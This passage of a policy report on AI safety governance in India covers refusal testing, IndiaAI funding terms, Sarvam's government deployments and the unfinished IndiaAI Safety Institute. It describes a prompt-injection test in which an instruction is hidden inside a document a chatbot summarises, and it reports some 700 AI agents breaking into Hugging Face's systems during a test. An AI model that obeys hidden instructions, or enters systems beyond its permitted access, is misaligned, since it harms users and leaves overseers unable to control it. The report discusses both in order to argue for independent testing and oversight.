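The true excess for questions of this kind is therefore likely to be between about 48 and 72 points. A result this large would be very hard to explain by chance. It would show that something the company added around the model was causing most of the refusals, but not whether that was a filter or hidden instructions, or why the company added it.

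The split of refusals between parties would be better evidence of motive than the total. If the test has 20 questions on each of three parties and the product refuses 14 about each, the company is probably avoiding politics in general. If the product refuses all 20 about the ruling party and 11 about each of the others, it is treating the ruling party differently. A split of 16, 13 and 13 could easily be chance, so the tester would need more questions before accusing the company of favouritism.

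An excess of zero wouldn't rule out political refusals added by the developer, because a company can train them into the weights. The product and the bare model might then both refuse 42 questions. The tester should therefore publish both refusal rates and the difference between them. When a developer builds on another company's model, the original weights are a useful second control, as they were for Krutrim's DeepSeek.

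## Finding out what public funding and government contracts require

A company can ignore journalists and researchers who ask about its filters and refusal rates, but it has more reason to answer a government that pays for its chips or buys its products. The IndiaAI Mission asks the developers it funds to commit to fairness and obey the law. Its published terms don't require them to red-team a model, meet a standard for refusing harmful requests or report failures.

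### The safety wording in the mission's call

IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the mission, issued its call for foundation models on 30 January 2025. IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* reports that it had received 506 proposals by the end of April, but leaves out the detailed selection criteria. Janmabhumi, a Malayalam newspaper, reprinted the criteria in English, and domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM* (2025) reported the same criteria at the time.

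Most of the safety wording comes under the heading "Ethical Considerations", where IndiaAI told applicants that it would look for:

- a "commitment to ensuring fairness, inclusivity, and bias mitigation";
- respect for "data protection, security, and ethical AI guidelines";
- compliance with the data protection act, the IT Act and other relevant regulations.

IndiaAI also wanted models to have "robust mechanisms" for reducing bias, and applicants had to describe their measures for fairness, transparency and privacy.

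An applicant could meet the first criterion with a well-written paragraph. The second might cover red-teaming, since Nasscom's Playbook recommends it. But IndiaAI didn't say which guidelines it meant, so it would struggle to show that a company had broken them. The third repeats duties that companies already have. IndiaAI also asked for a plan to evaluate and improve each model over time, but said the purpose was to keep up with new needs, data and technology. It didn't mention harmful requests, jailbreaks or testing before release.

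*Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*, IndiaAI's own summary of the call, lists the team, approach, timelines, use cases, scalability and finances as the grounds for selection, and leaves out ethics. The list may be abridged, but an applicant reading it would have had little reason to devote much of a proposal to safety. IndiaAI also wanted timelines to be "Aggressive but Realistic", which leaves less room for testing at the end.

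The Indian Navy asked for more than IndiaAI did, partly because it was ordering a system for its own use while IndiaAI was trying to start an industry. *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, a call from the defence ministry's innovation programme, iDEX, includes "guardrails, evaluation, red-teaming, observability and lifecycle management" in the work. But IndiaAI also reserved a perpetual licence for the government to use the models it funds for public purposes, so it too had a buyer's reasons to ask for tests.

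### Payments, shares and open release

IndiaAI pays developers in instalments, as grants or computing credits, when they reach agreed milestones. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reported from the call that IndiaAI may later invest more in exchange for shares, on mutually agreed terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* reported that Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, said developers could sell their models commercially, the government would keep "full autonomy" to use them for public good, and the models would comply with the data protection act.

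Each selected developer signs a funding or investment agreement. IndiaAI does not appear to have published any of these, so they could contain safety conditions unknown to outsiders. A citizen can request an agreement under India's Right to Information Act, although officials may withhold commercial secrets unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure.

The milestones are equally hard to check. Some accounts say Sarvam agreed to build a model with 70 billion parameters, while *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* gives the figure as 120 billion. Sarvam delivered models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Only Sarvam and the government have seen the document that would show whether these models met, missed or replaced the original target.

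The size of Sarvam's subsidy is unclear. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the government pays the full computing cost of foundation models and 40 per cent for other work. But it put Sarvam's subsidy at ₹98.68 crore on a project costing ₹246.71 crore, which is 40 per cent. PIB counts ₹246.72 crore, almost exactly the full cost, as support from the mission.

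The government may have covered the other ₹148 crore in return for shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June 2026 that Sarvam had issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, debt that must later turn into shares, in return for subsidised computing. Officials expected the government to end up with 1 to 2 per cent of the company, worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation. A shareholder that small has little say in how a company tests its products, but the stake gives the government a financial interest in the growth of a company that MeitY also oversees.

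The call let developers keep the intellectual property and did not require them to release their models openly. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* reports that Sarvam promised to release its mission-funded models under permissive licences after Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, and others asked why taxpayer-subsidised work should stay closed. Sarvam kept that promise, so researchers can test the 30B and 105B models without permission. The mission is also supporting Sarvam's next model, which is to have more than a trillion parameters, but it's unclear whether the company must release that model under a permissive licence too.

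Independent researchers have received very little of the subsidised computing. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis by ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Model builders received about ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore committed, or 83 per cent. Researchers, students and fellows received about ₹10 crore, or 0.8 per cent, and some of them got as little as ₹18. University researchers have produced the most careful safety results on Sarvam's models, and a slightly larger share would pay for a lot more of that work. Model builders should still get more than researchers, because training a large model costs far more than testing one.

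### The Aadhaar system

Sarvam's work for the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, includes voice services, real-time feedback on enrolment and fraud alerts in ten languages. The voice services were in use by August 2026, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). The system runs on UIDAI's secure premises, so the authority doesn't have to send callers' details to Sarvam's cloud.

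Fraud alerts carry the greatest risk of harm, because honest users vastly outnumber fraudsters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system checks one million transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 95 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest transactions:

correct alerts: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

false alerts: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

About 91 per cent of the alerts would concern innocent people, even though the system sounds accurate. If an officer checks each alert, most of those people will face a short delay at worst. If an alert automatically blocks someone's Aadhaar, they could lose access to a pension or food ration. The false alarm rate may also be higher for some groups, for example if the system is worse at recognising rural accents.

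UIDAI and Sarvam do not appear to have disclosed how often the alerts are wrong, what happens after an alert, or how a person can challenge one.

### Indus in the Maharashtra government

In August 2026 the state of Maharashtra approved Sarvam's assistant, Indus, for use by about 2,500 officials across its departments. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* reported that the officials would use it to research policies and precedents, draft notes and replies to citizens, translate documents, summarise government schemes, analyse data and turn scanned records into searchable text.

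In most of these tasks, an official still makes the decision, which is a safeguard if the official has time to check the software's output. A busy clerk may not read a 60-page scheme to check whether the summary left out an eligible group. Errors in scanned records can be harder to catch. If the software misreads a digit in an old land record, later searches may miss the record without anyone noticing.

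Policy research is a particular worry because Artificial Analysis found a high hallucination rate in the original 105B, the model behind Indus. The state should test the version its officials now use.

Sarvam told the magazine that Indus would run on secure, audited infrastructure in India and that the state could inspect the systems. The right to inspect could be valuable if it covers test results and records of wrong answers as well as servers. An infrastructure audit normally checks who can access the data and how well the operator protects it, so it wouldn't show whether Indus summarises Marathi documents accurately.

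The table compares what PIB and Open Magazine reported about the two systems. The contracts may contain more.

| Safeguard | Aadhaar services | Indus in Maharashtra |
|---|---|---|
| Data location | UIDAI's own premises | Servers in India |
| Access | Inside UIDAI's secure systems, with no details of who can see conversations | State may inspect the systems, with no details of what that includes |
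| Human review | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, though Indus is meant to prepare first drafts |
| Reporting and correcting errors | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Accuracy in each language | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Sarvam has since moved into more sensitive work. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) reported that the company made a five-year agreement with the defence ministry in October to build applications for the army, navy and air force, including decision support. Wrong advice to a commander could do far more damage than a bad summary of a welfare scheme, so the Navy's list of tests would be a sensible minimum for that contract.

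### What keeping data in India protects against

Keeping data in India protects against a foreign company storing Indian users' questions, training its next model on them or handing them to its own government. If the model also runs in India, a foreign supplier can't cut off the service overnight. These are serious risks for an identity authority or a state government.

Local servers do much less to prevent theft. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe underground markets that sell prompts and answers stolen from companies that host AI models, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. The stolen text can include login tokens and the network addresses of banks' core systems. They argue that India has no mature security standard for these hosting companies, so customers can't easily tell which ones are careful. Data can also leave the country if an application lets a model search the web or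 use foreign software.

Hosting a model on Indian servers does not affect the quality of its answers, because its parameters are the same wherever it runs. A model that associates Dalits with cleaning work or invents a rule about pensions will do so in India too, just as Yotta's myShakti still repeated official Chinese positions.

### The Token Factory dispute

Sarvam began hosting open models in India in July 2026, when it launched Sarvam Inference. In mid-November it announced Token Factory, which gives businesses a choice of models through a single API and charges them by the token. Business Standard listed Sarvam's own 105B, two DeepSeek models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, two of Z.AI's GLM models and Google's Gemma 4. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reported that Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens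 a day on one of the DeepSeek models. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar estimated India's total use at a few trillion tokens a day, so this was already a substantial business.

Critics objected online that a company given public support to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI was now selling Chinese models. That same week, co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony".

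The founders replied that the chips behind the service were "entirely funded by private money" and separate from those the mission had subsidised. Kumar said that selling tokens would help pay for building models. Raghavan argued that Indians who use models on foreign servers pay for the tokens and also give up their data, and that hosting the models in India prevents that loss of data. His position is therefore more consistent than it first appeared, because hosting a Chinese model locally does reduce one kind of dependence, although India would still rely on Chinese companies for the next version.

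On 25 November S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, sided with Sarvam. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) quotes him as saying the ministry saw no misuse of the mission's support, "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience. He said the support was for building models and that AI companies also needed a way to earn money. He added that several other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar services, and that the government itself used open-weight models internally so that data would not leave the country.

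Krishnan didn't mention an audit, so his conclusion seems to depend largely on Sarvam's word. Some independent evidence supports it. The mission gave Sarvam access to Nvidia H100 chips in Yotta's data centres, but Dhruvaraj reported in August that the company had about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Dhruvaraj also reported that Sarvam had raised close to $349 million since 2023, so it could have afforded separate hardware. MeitY could settle the matter by checking the purchase records and the usage logs of the subsidised chips.

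The subsidy may still have helped Token Factory indirectly, because Sarvam could spend on it what it saved on training. But almost any subsidy frees up money in this way, and the published call doesn't prevent developers from running another business or hosting foreign models. Singh had even told applicants that they could build their proposed models on existing open-source ones. Critics therefore have a stronger case against the subsidy's terms than against Sarvam's compliance with them. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company receiving public support must answer for the technology it promised, but they too put more blame on the policy, which they say concentrates computing in a few chosen companies.

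Both sides argued about who paid for the chips and where the data went. In their reported remarks, neither the founders nor Krishnan addressed how the hosted models respond to dangerous or political questions. Sarvam does not appear to have published safety tests of any of the hosted models or said whether it applies the same filter to every model.

That matters because customers can easily switch models. A business that tested the 105B can move to DeepSeek by changing the model's name in its software, and may not realise that the refusals, biases and political positions have changed too. Token Factory also caches reusable parts of earlier prompts to save computing, so a hospital or bank should ask how long Sarvam keeps them and how it separates different customers' data.

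Sarvam could run the Pilani researchers' 2,394 prompts through each hosted model and publish the refusal rates beside the prices. MeitY could also require the same for mission-funded models before it pays the next instalment. It wouldn't need a new law, because it already ties payments to milestones.

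## Establishing what the IndiaAI Safety Institute checks

If MeitY made safety tests a condition of its payments, the obvious candidate to run them would be the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the ministry announced in January 2025. The institute does not appear to have tested any Indian model, before or after release, and the government had probably not finished setting it up by late 2026.

### From the 2024 debate to a call for partners

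Britain launched the first AI safety institute after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, partly to build its own ability to test advanced models. The United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada soon followed. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued that India should consider one too. They expected companies to support the idea because testing expertise could help prevent burdensome regulation.

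*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) found opinion divided three months later. Supporters thought an institute could supply testing skills that the government lacked and give developing countries more say in global standards. Sceptics in industry and government feared another regulator, and some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director, suggested a shared centre, perhaps at a leading university, where Indian and foreign technologists would get labs, cheap computing and open models. Ministries would still make the rules. This would calm fears of a new regulator, but such a centre might never check a company's model.

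The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and how it would operate. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the government saw the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator". MeitY's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describes the whole IndiaAI Mission at length and mentions the consultation, but doesn't answer his question.

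Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the institute a few weeks later, along with the call for Indian foundation models, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The same division of MeitY therefore became responsible for both funding the models and setting up the body that might later test them. On 9 May 2025, the division invited organisations to partner with the institute. It extended the deadline by a month and closed applications on 9 July.

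### How the hub and its partners would work

IndiaAI chose a "hub and spoke" design, with a central office and a network of partner institutions. Each partner sets up a cell within its own organisation. The hub assigns work to each cell based on the partner's expertise and the work it proposed in its application, and can change the assignments as needs change. The government funds the partners through grants, but IndiaAI's summary of the call doesn't give the amounts.

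This suits a country with so many languages, because a cell in Odisha could find native speakers to mark answers in Odia while one in Chennai worked on Tamil. But the cells would need a common method. If each chose its own questions and its own definition of a refusal, as the two university teams that tested Sarvam-M did, nobody could compare the results. Setting that method may be the central office's most important job.

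Universities, companies, start-ups and government agencies could all apply. IndiaAI's summary has no rule against partners that also build models, although the detailed guidelines may include one. IIT Bombay, for example, leads the BharatGen consortium, so a cell there shouldn't judge BharatGen's models.

### Whether the institute exists yet

Official statements differ on whether the IndiaAI Safety Institute has been established yet. IndiaAI wrote in its call for partners that the institute "has been established". The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026* reported a 2025 government statement in similar terms, and in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already working to build trust in AI. But a July 2026 government release, reproduced in *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*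 on the official information portal Vikaspedia, states that the institute "is being established".

The latest evidence is a statement made on 7 October 2026 by Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer. He said the mission intended to fund more safety projects following the institute's formal constitution, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). This could mean that the institute had already been formally constituted, but the July release makes it more likely that this was still to come.

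The government does not seem to have published a founding date or order for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, although the creation of two related bodies has been reported. MeitY constituted the AI Governance and Economic Group, a committee of ministries that steers AI policy, on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. Days later, News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported that the group also had an advisory committee.

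The institute probably exists as a programme inside IndiaAI but not yet as a separate organisation. IndiaAI has announced it, written a mandate and invited partners, so officials can loosely say they have established it. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article from 1 October, defines such institutes as organisations designed to test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it, and India still lacked one by that definition.

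Other signs of a working organisation are also missing.

| Sign of a working institute | Public evidence as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Director and staff | None named |
| Partner institutions | None named, 17 months after applications closed |
| Budget | No separate figure |
| Standards or research under its own name | None apparent |
| Tests of particular models | None apparent |

The government may have hired people or chosen partners without publicising it. A right-to-information request for the list of partners would be a simple way to find out.

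In March, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) reproduced the mission's five-year budget, which has no line for the institute. The total is the same one the cabinet approved for the mission ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute. Unless the government has added money since, the central office, partner cells and all the research projects must share the safety pillar's ₹20.46 crore, an average of about ₹4.1 crore a year.

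### The 13 research projects

The pillar's research is further along than the institute. IndiaAI had selected eight projects by December 2024, when it opened a second round. It chose five of the more than 400 proposals it received in that round, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The total was still 13 in October 2026.

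| Round | Project | Run by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
| 1 | Synthetic data for reducing bias | IIT Roorkee |
| 1 | Reducing bias in health-care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| 1 | Explainable and private AI for security | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology |
| 1 | Machine learning that protects privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
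| 1 | Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| 1 | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation | Civic Data Labs |
| 1 | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk in language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| 2 | Saakshya, a deepfake detector | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras |
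| 2 | AI Vishleshak, for detecting deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic service |
| 2 | Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur |
| 2 | Gender bias in language models for farming | Digital Futures Lab and Karya |
| 2 | Anvil, a security-testing tool for generative AI | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad |

Only four of the projects have titles that mention language models or generative models: the unlearning work, Track-LLM, the farming study and Anvil. But an auditor could also use ParakhAI or the fairness tools to test a chatbot, and the fake-voice detector is directly relevant to the risk that criminals will misuse voice cloning of the kind Sarvam sells.

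Three of the five second-round projects concern deepfakes, an urgent problem for courts and the police. IndiaAI had also invited proposals on watermarking and labelling, but none of the five winning titles mentions either. A good Indian watermark would have helped speech-model developers comply with the labelling rules that MeitY introduced four months later.

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecom department's technical standards body, is a partner in three of the projects. The results of those projects could therefore enter official standards, where buyers might encounter them.

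### Three projects in detail

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a model that has already learned it. The surest way is to train a new model without the data, which is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters instead. In one common approach, the software minimises:

error on data to keep − λ × error on data to forget

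The minus sign means that training rewards the model for getting worse at the unwanted material, and λ sets how strong that reward is. If λ is too high, the model loses other abilities, and if it is too low, traces of the data remain.

IIT Jodhpur's work on this could help developers erase the data of someone who withdraws consent, a problem that Nasscom's Playbook left unsolved, and remove instructions for making weapons. Proving that the information is gone is the hard part, because a model may stop giving someone's address in English but still give it in Hindi, or recover it after a little more training. A fair test would include several languages, reworded questions and an attempt to teach the model the information again.

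The farming project, by the research group Digital Futures Lab and the data organisation Karya, is closer to a test that someone could run on Sarvam's or BharatGen's models. Suppose a man and a woman ask a chatbot which crop to plant or how to get a loan, with every other detail the same. If it tells him about loans for machinery and tells her to ask her husband, it is biased. Testers would need hundreds of such pairs, because one difference could be chance. A test translated from English might also miss bias specific to Indian languages. In Hindi, for example, verb endings often reveal the speaker's gender, so a model can treat women differently even if they never mention it. According to its title, the project will produce benchmarks as digital public goods, which should mean that anyone can use them.

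Anvil tackles security through penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. To test a chatbot, the tester might hide an instruction inside a document, ask for a summary, and see whether the model follows the instruction. A model that refuses every openly harmful request can still fail this test. The officials in Maharashtra who use Indus could realistically face such an attack.

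The government's accounts don't report a finished product from any of these three. The July 2026 release describes the 13 projects by theme, with the fairness tools and the auditing framework still under development. Researchers may have published papers without mentioning the mission, and the second-round teams have had only about a year. IIT Jodhpur has had about two years, so readers can reasonably ask which models its method has worked on.

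Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained more broadly to Business Standard that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". This is too sweeping if it includes university work, since researchers have published safety tests in Indian languages, such as *IndicSafeEval*. But Sarvam's and Krutrim's main launch documents include no results from any such test, and developers would find an official benchmark harder to ignore.

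### Whether the institute could test Indian models

In 2025 IndiaAI gave the institute four tasks: developing tools and benchmarks, writing frameworks and guidelines for India, running training, and preparing the country for next-generation AI. Testing companies' models was not among them. The July 2026 release lists "test AI systems" as one of the institute's tasks, but doesn't give it any means of getting access to a model.

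How much that matters depends on the model.

| Task | What the institute needs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test published weights, such as Sarvam's 30B and 105B | A copy and suitable hardware | Free to do so |
| Test a public chatbot, such as Indus | An account | Free to do so, but without seeing the filters or hidden instructions |
| Test a model before release | The developer's cooperation | By agreement only |
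| Inspect training data, red-teaming results or logs | Cooperation, or a legal power to demand them | By agreement only |
| Order a fix or delay a release | A legal power | No such power |

A lack of legal power is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of tests on the most important Indian models, and the IndiaAI Mission has plenty of GPUs to run the tests.

Money is a poor explanation too, at least for basic tests. The main cost of repeating the Pilani study is marking the 2,394 answers. Suppose that native speakers charge ₹50 for each, a figure chosen only for illustration. Marking the answers of 20 models, one for each proposal that the government has decided to support, would cost:

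20 × 2,394 × ₹50 ≈ ₹24 lakh (₹2.4 million)

That is about 6 per cent of the pillar's average annual budget. Good tests for biological or cyber risks would cost much more and need specialists, whom India may struggle to hire.

Before release, only the developer has the model, so the institute can test it only if the developer agrees to give access. The IndiaAI Mission could ask for that access in its funding agreements, which are unpublished and may already include such a request. The mission does not appear to have funded Krutrim, so Krutrim would not have had that reason to agree.

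Another public body, the national cybersecurity agency CERT-In, has moved faster on audits. It has powers under the IT Act to demand information from companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), it issued guidelines on AI security audits in November 2026 that set four levels of risk and don't relax standards for start-ups whose systems are high-risk or critical. But CERT-In didn't say which legal provision is behind the guidelines, when they apply or what happens to a company that ignores them. MeitY's 2024 advisory on AI models had much the same weakness.

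The rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. Government sources said in September that companies must already report AI safety incidents to the authorities, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They were probably referring to CERT-In's 2022 directions, which give companies six hours to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems. Under those directions, Sarvam would have to report a hacker breaking into its servers, but probably not a chatbot giving a farmer dangerous advice about pesticide.

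### The institute's place in India and abroad

In the structure that grew out of the AI Governance Guidelines, the AI Governance and Economic Group decides on strategy, an expert committee advises it, and the institute does research, writes standards and runs tests. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that MeitY's top civil servant chairs the expert committee, whose members include Nasscom and Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. It adds that people have questioned how comprehensive the arrangement is, apparently because the governance group leaves out bodies such as the central bank and the competition regulator. The omission would matter if the institute found a fault in a bank's chatbot, since the central bank, unlike the institute, could order a fix.

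The institute's independence is a bigger problem. MeitY funds Sarvam's models, expects to hold shares in the company and publicly defended it over Token Factory. If the institute stays inside the ministry's IndiaAI division, its staff would have to criticise products that their employer promotes. Promising to publish every test result and letting outsiders rerun the tests would each reduce the risk of bias.

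India has also had a limited part in international work. Ten countries and the European Union signed the May 2024 statement that began a network of safety institutes, whose members share testing resources and findings. India did not sign it, although it did sign the Seoul summit's ministerial statement. The network's current member list would show whether India has joined since. Membership would give Indian testers access to methods that took other countries years to develop, and in return they could offer tests in languages that few other members know well.

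After China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety incidents, Shrivastava argued that India and other countries should help write any rules that follow. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reported that other experts wanted India to write rules for its own problems with deepfakes and cyberattacks. Either way, India would have more influence if it had its own test results.

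### Whether research should come before powers

In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, Urvashi Aneja (2026), the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argues for independent testing. According to Aneja, India measures AI's success by counting users, sectors and languages, none of which shows whether a system works or whom it harms. Most Indian applications also depend on a few American companies. Aneja thinks India could address both problems by evaluating models itself and choosing among them, including foreign ones, on its own terms. But evaluation is "the piece India has invested in least".

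Aneja's proposal uses the government's buying power. Before a ministry bought a system, an independent evaluator would check how well it performs in Indian languages and how safe it is where people will use it. Monitoring would continue after launch for high-stakes uses. The government could apply this to Sarvam's work on Aadhaar without a new law, because a buyer can set its own conditions. The proposal would not cover a free chatbot or downloaded weights that no public body buys. She also has an interest in the outcome, since her organisation runs one of the 13 projects and might do some of the evaluating, but the argument doesn't depend on who gets the work.

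Aneja also gives good evidence for caution, citing a review of 445 tests for language models. It found that only 16 per cent used rigorous methods to compare models, and about half did not define the qualities they were meant to measure, such as "harmlessness". If an official body used tests like these to decide on releases, it could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. This is the best argument for doing the research and writing the standards first, and IndiaAI's original mandate for the institute follows that order.

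The argument is much weaker against testing by an institute that has no regulatory powers. Britain's institute had no such powers, and it had tested five models by June 2024, within eight months of the Bletchley summit. Testers also learn which methods work by using them. If an early test by the Indian institute turned out to be flawed, the institute could publish a correction, and no company would have had to delay a launch.

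*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) praises the country's governance plans but calls for experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect", along with mandatory incident reporting and tiered rules on access. Ravindran sits on the government's own expert committee. The paper's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which some 700 AI agents from a leading laboratory got into the company's systems during a test. The laboratory needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened. Indian models are far less capable than those agents, but the case illustrates why a developer's own monitoring may not be enough.

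Two specialists disagree about what powers should follow. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured told Business Standard (*AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026) that India needs an independent regulator for high-risk and frontier AI "with actual teeth", able to demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. He said lower-risk uses could stay under voluntary standards. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X argued that India mostly uses other countries' models, so a general AI law could burden start-ups for little benefit. He would build testing capacity first and keep the rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a model at frontier scale or a system causes widespread harm. But he would make rules binding for AI used in hiring, credit, insurance or public services.

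Mangalwedhe's and Padmanabhuni's positions on Sarvam are closer than they sound. Its 105B model is well below the European Union's computing threshold for systemic risk, so Mangalwedhe would probably leave the release of its weights to voluntary standards, and Padmanabhuni might not consider it frontier AI. But Sarvam's services for Aadhaar and for Maharashtra's officials are public services, so even Mangalwedhe's lighter approach would put them under binding rules. The government is most likely to propose such rules in the consultation paper that MeitY has delayed. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that the paper would form the foundation of India's regulatory framework for AI.
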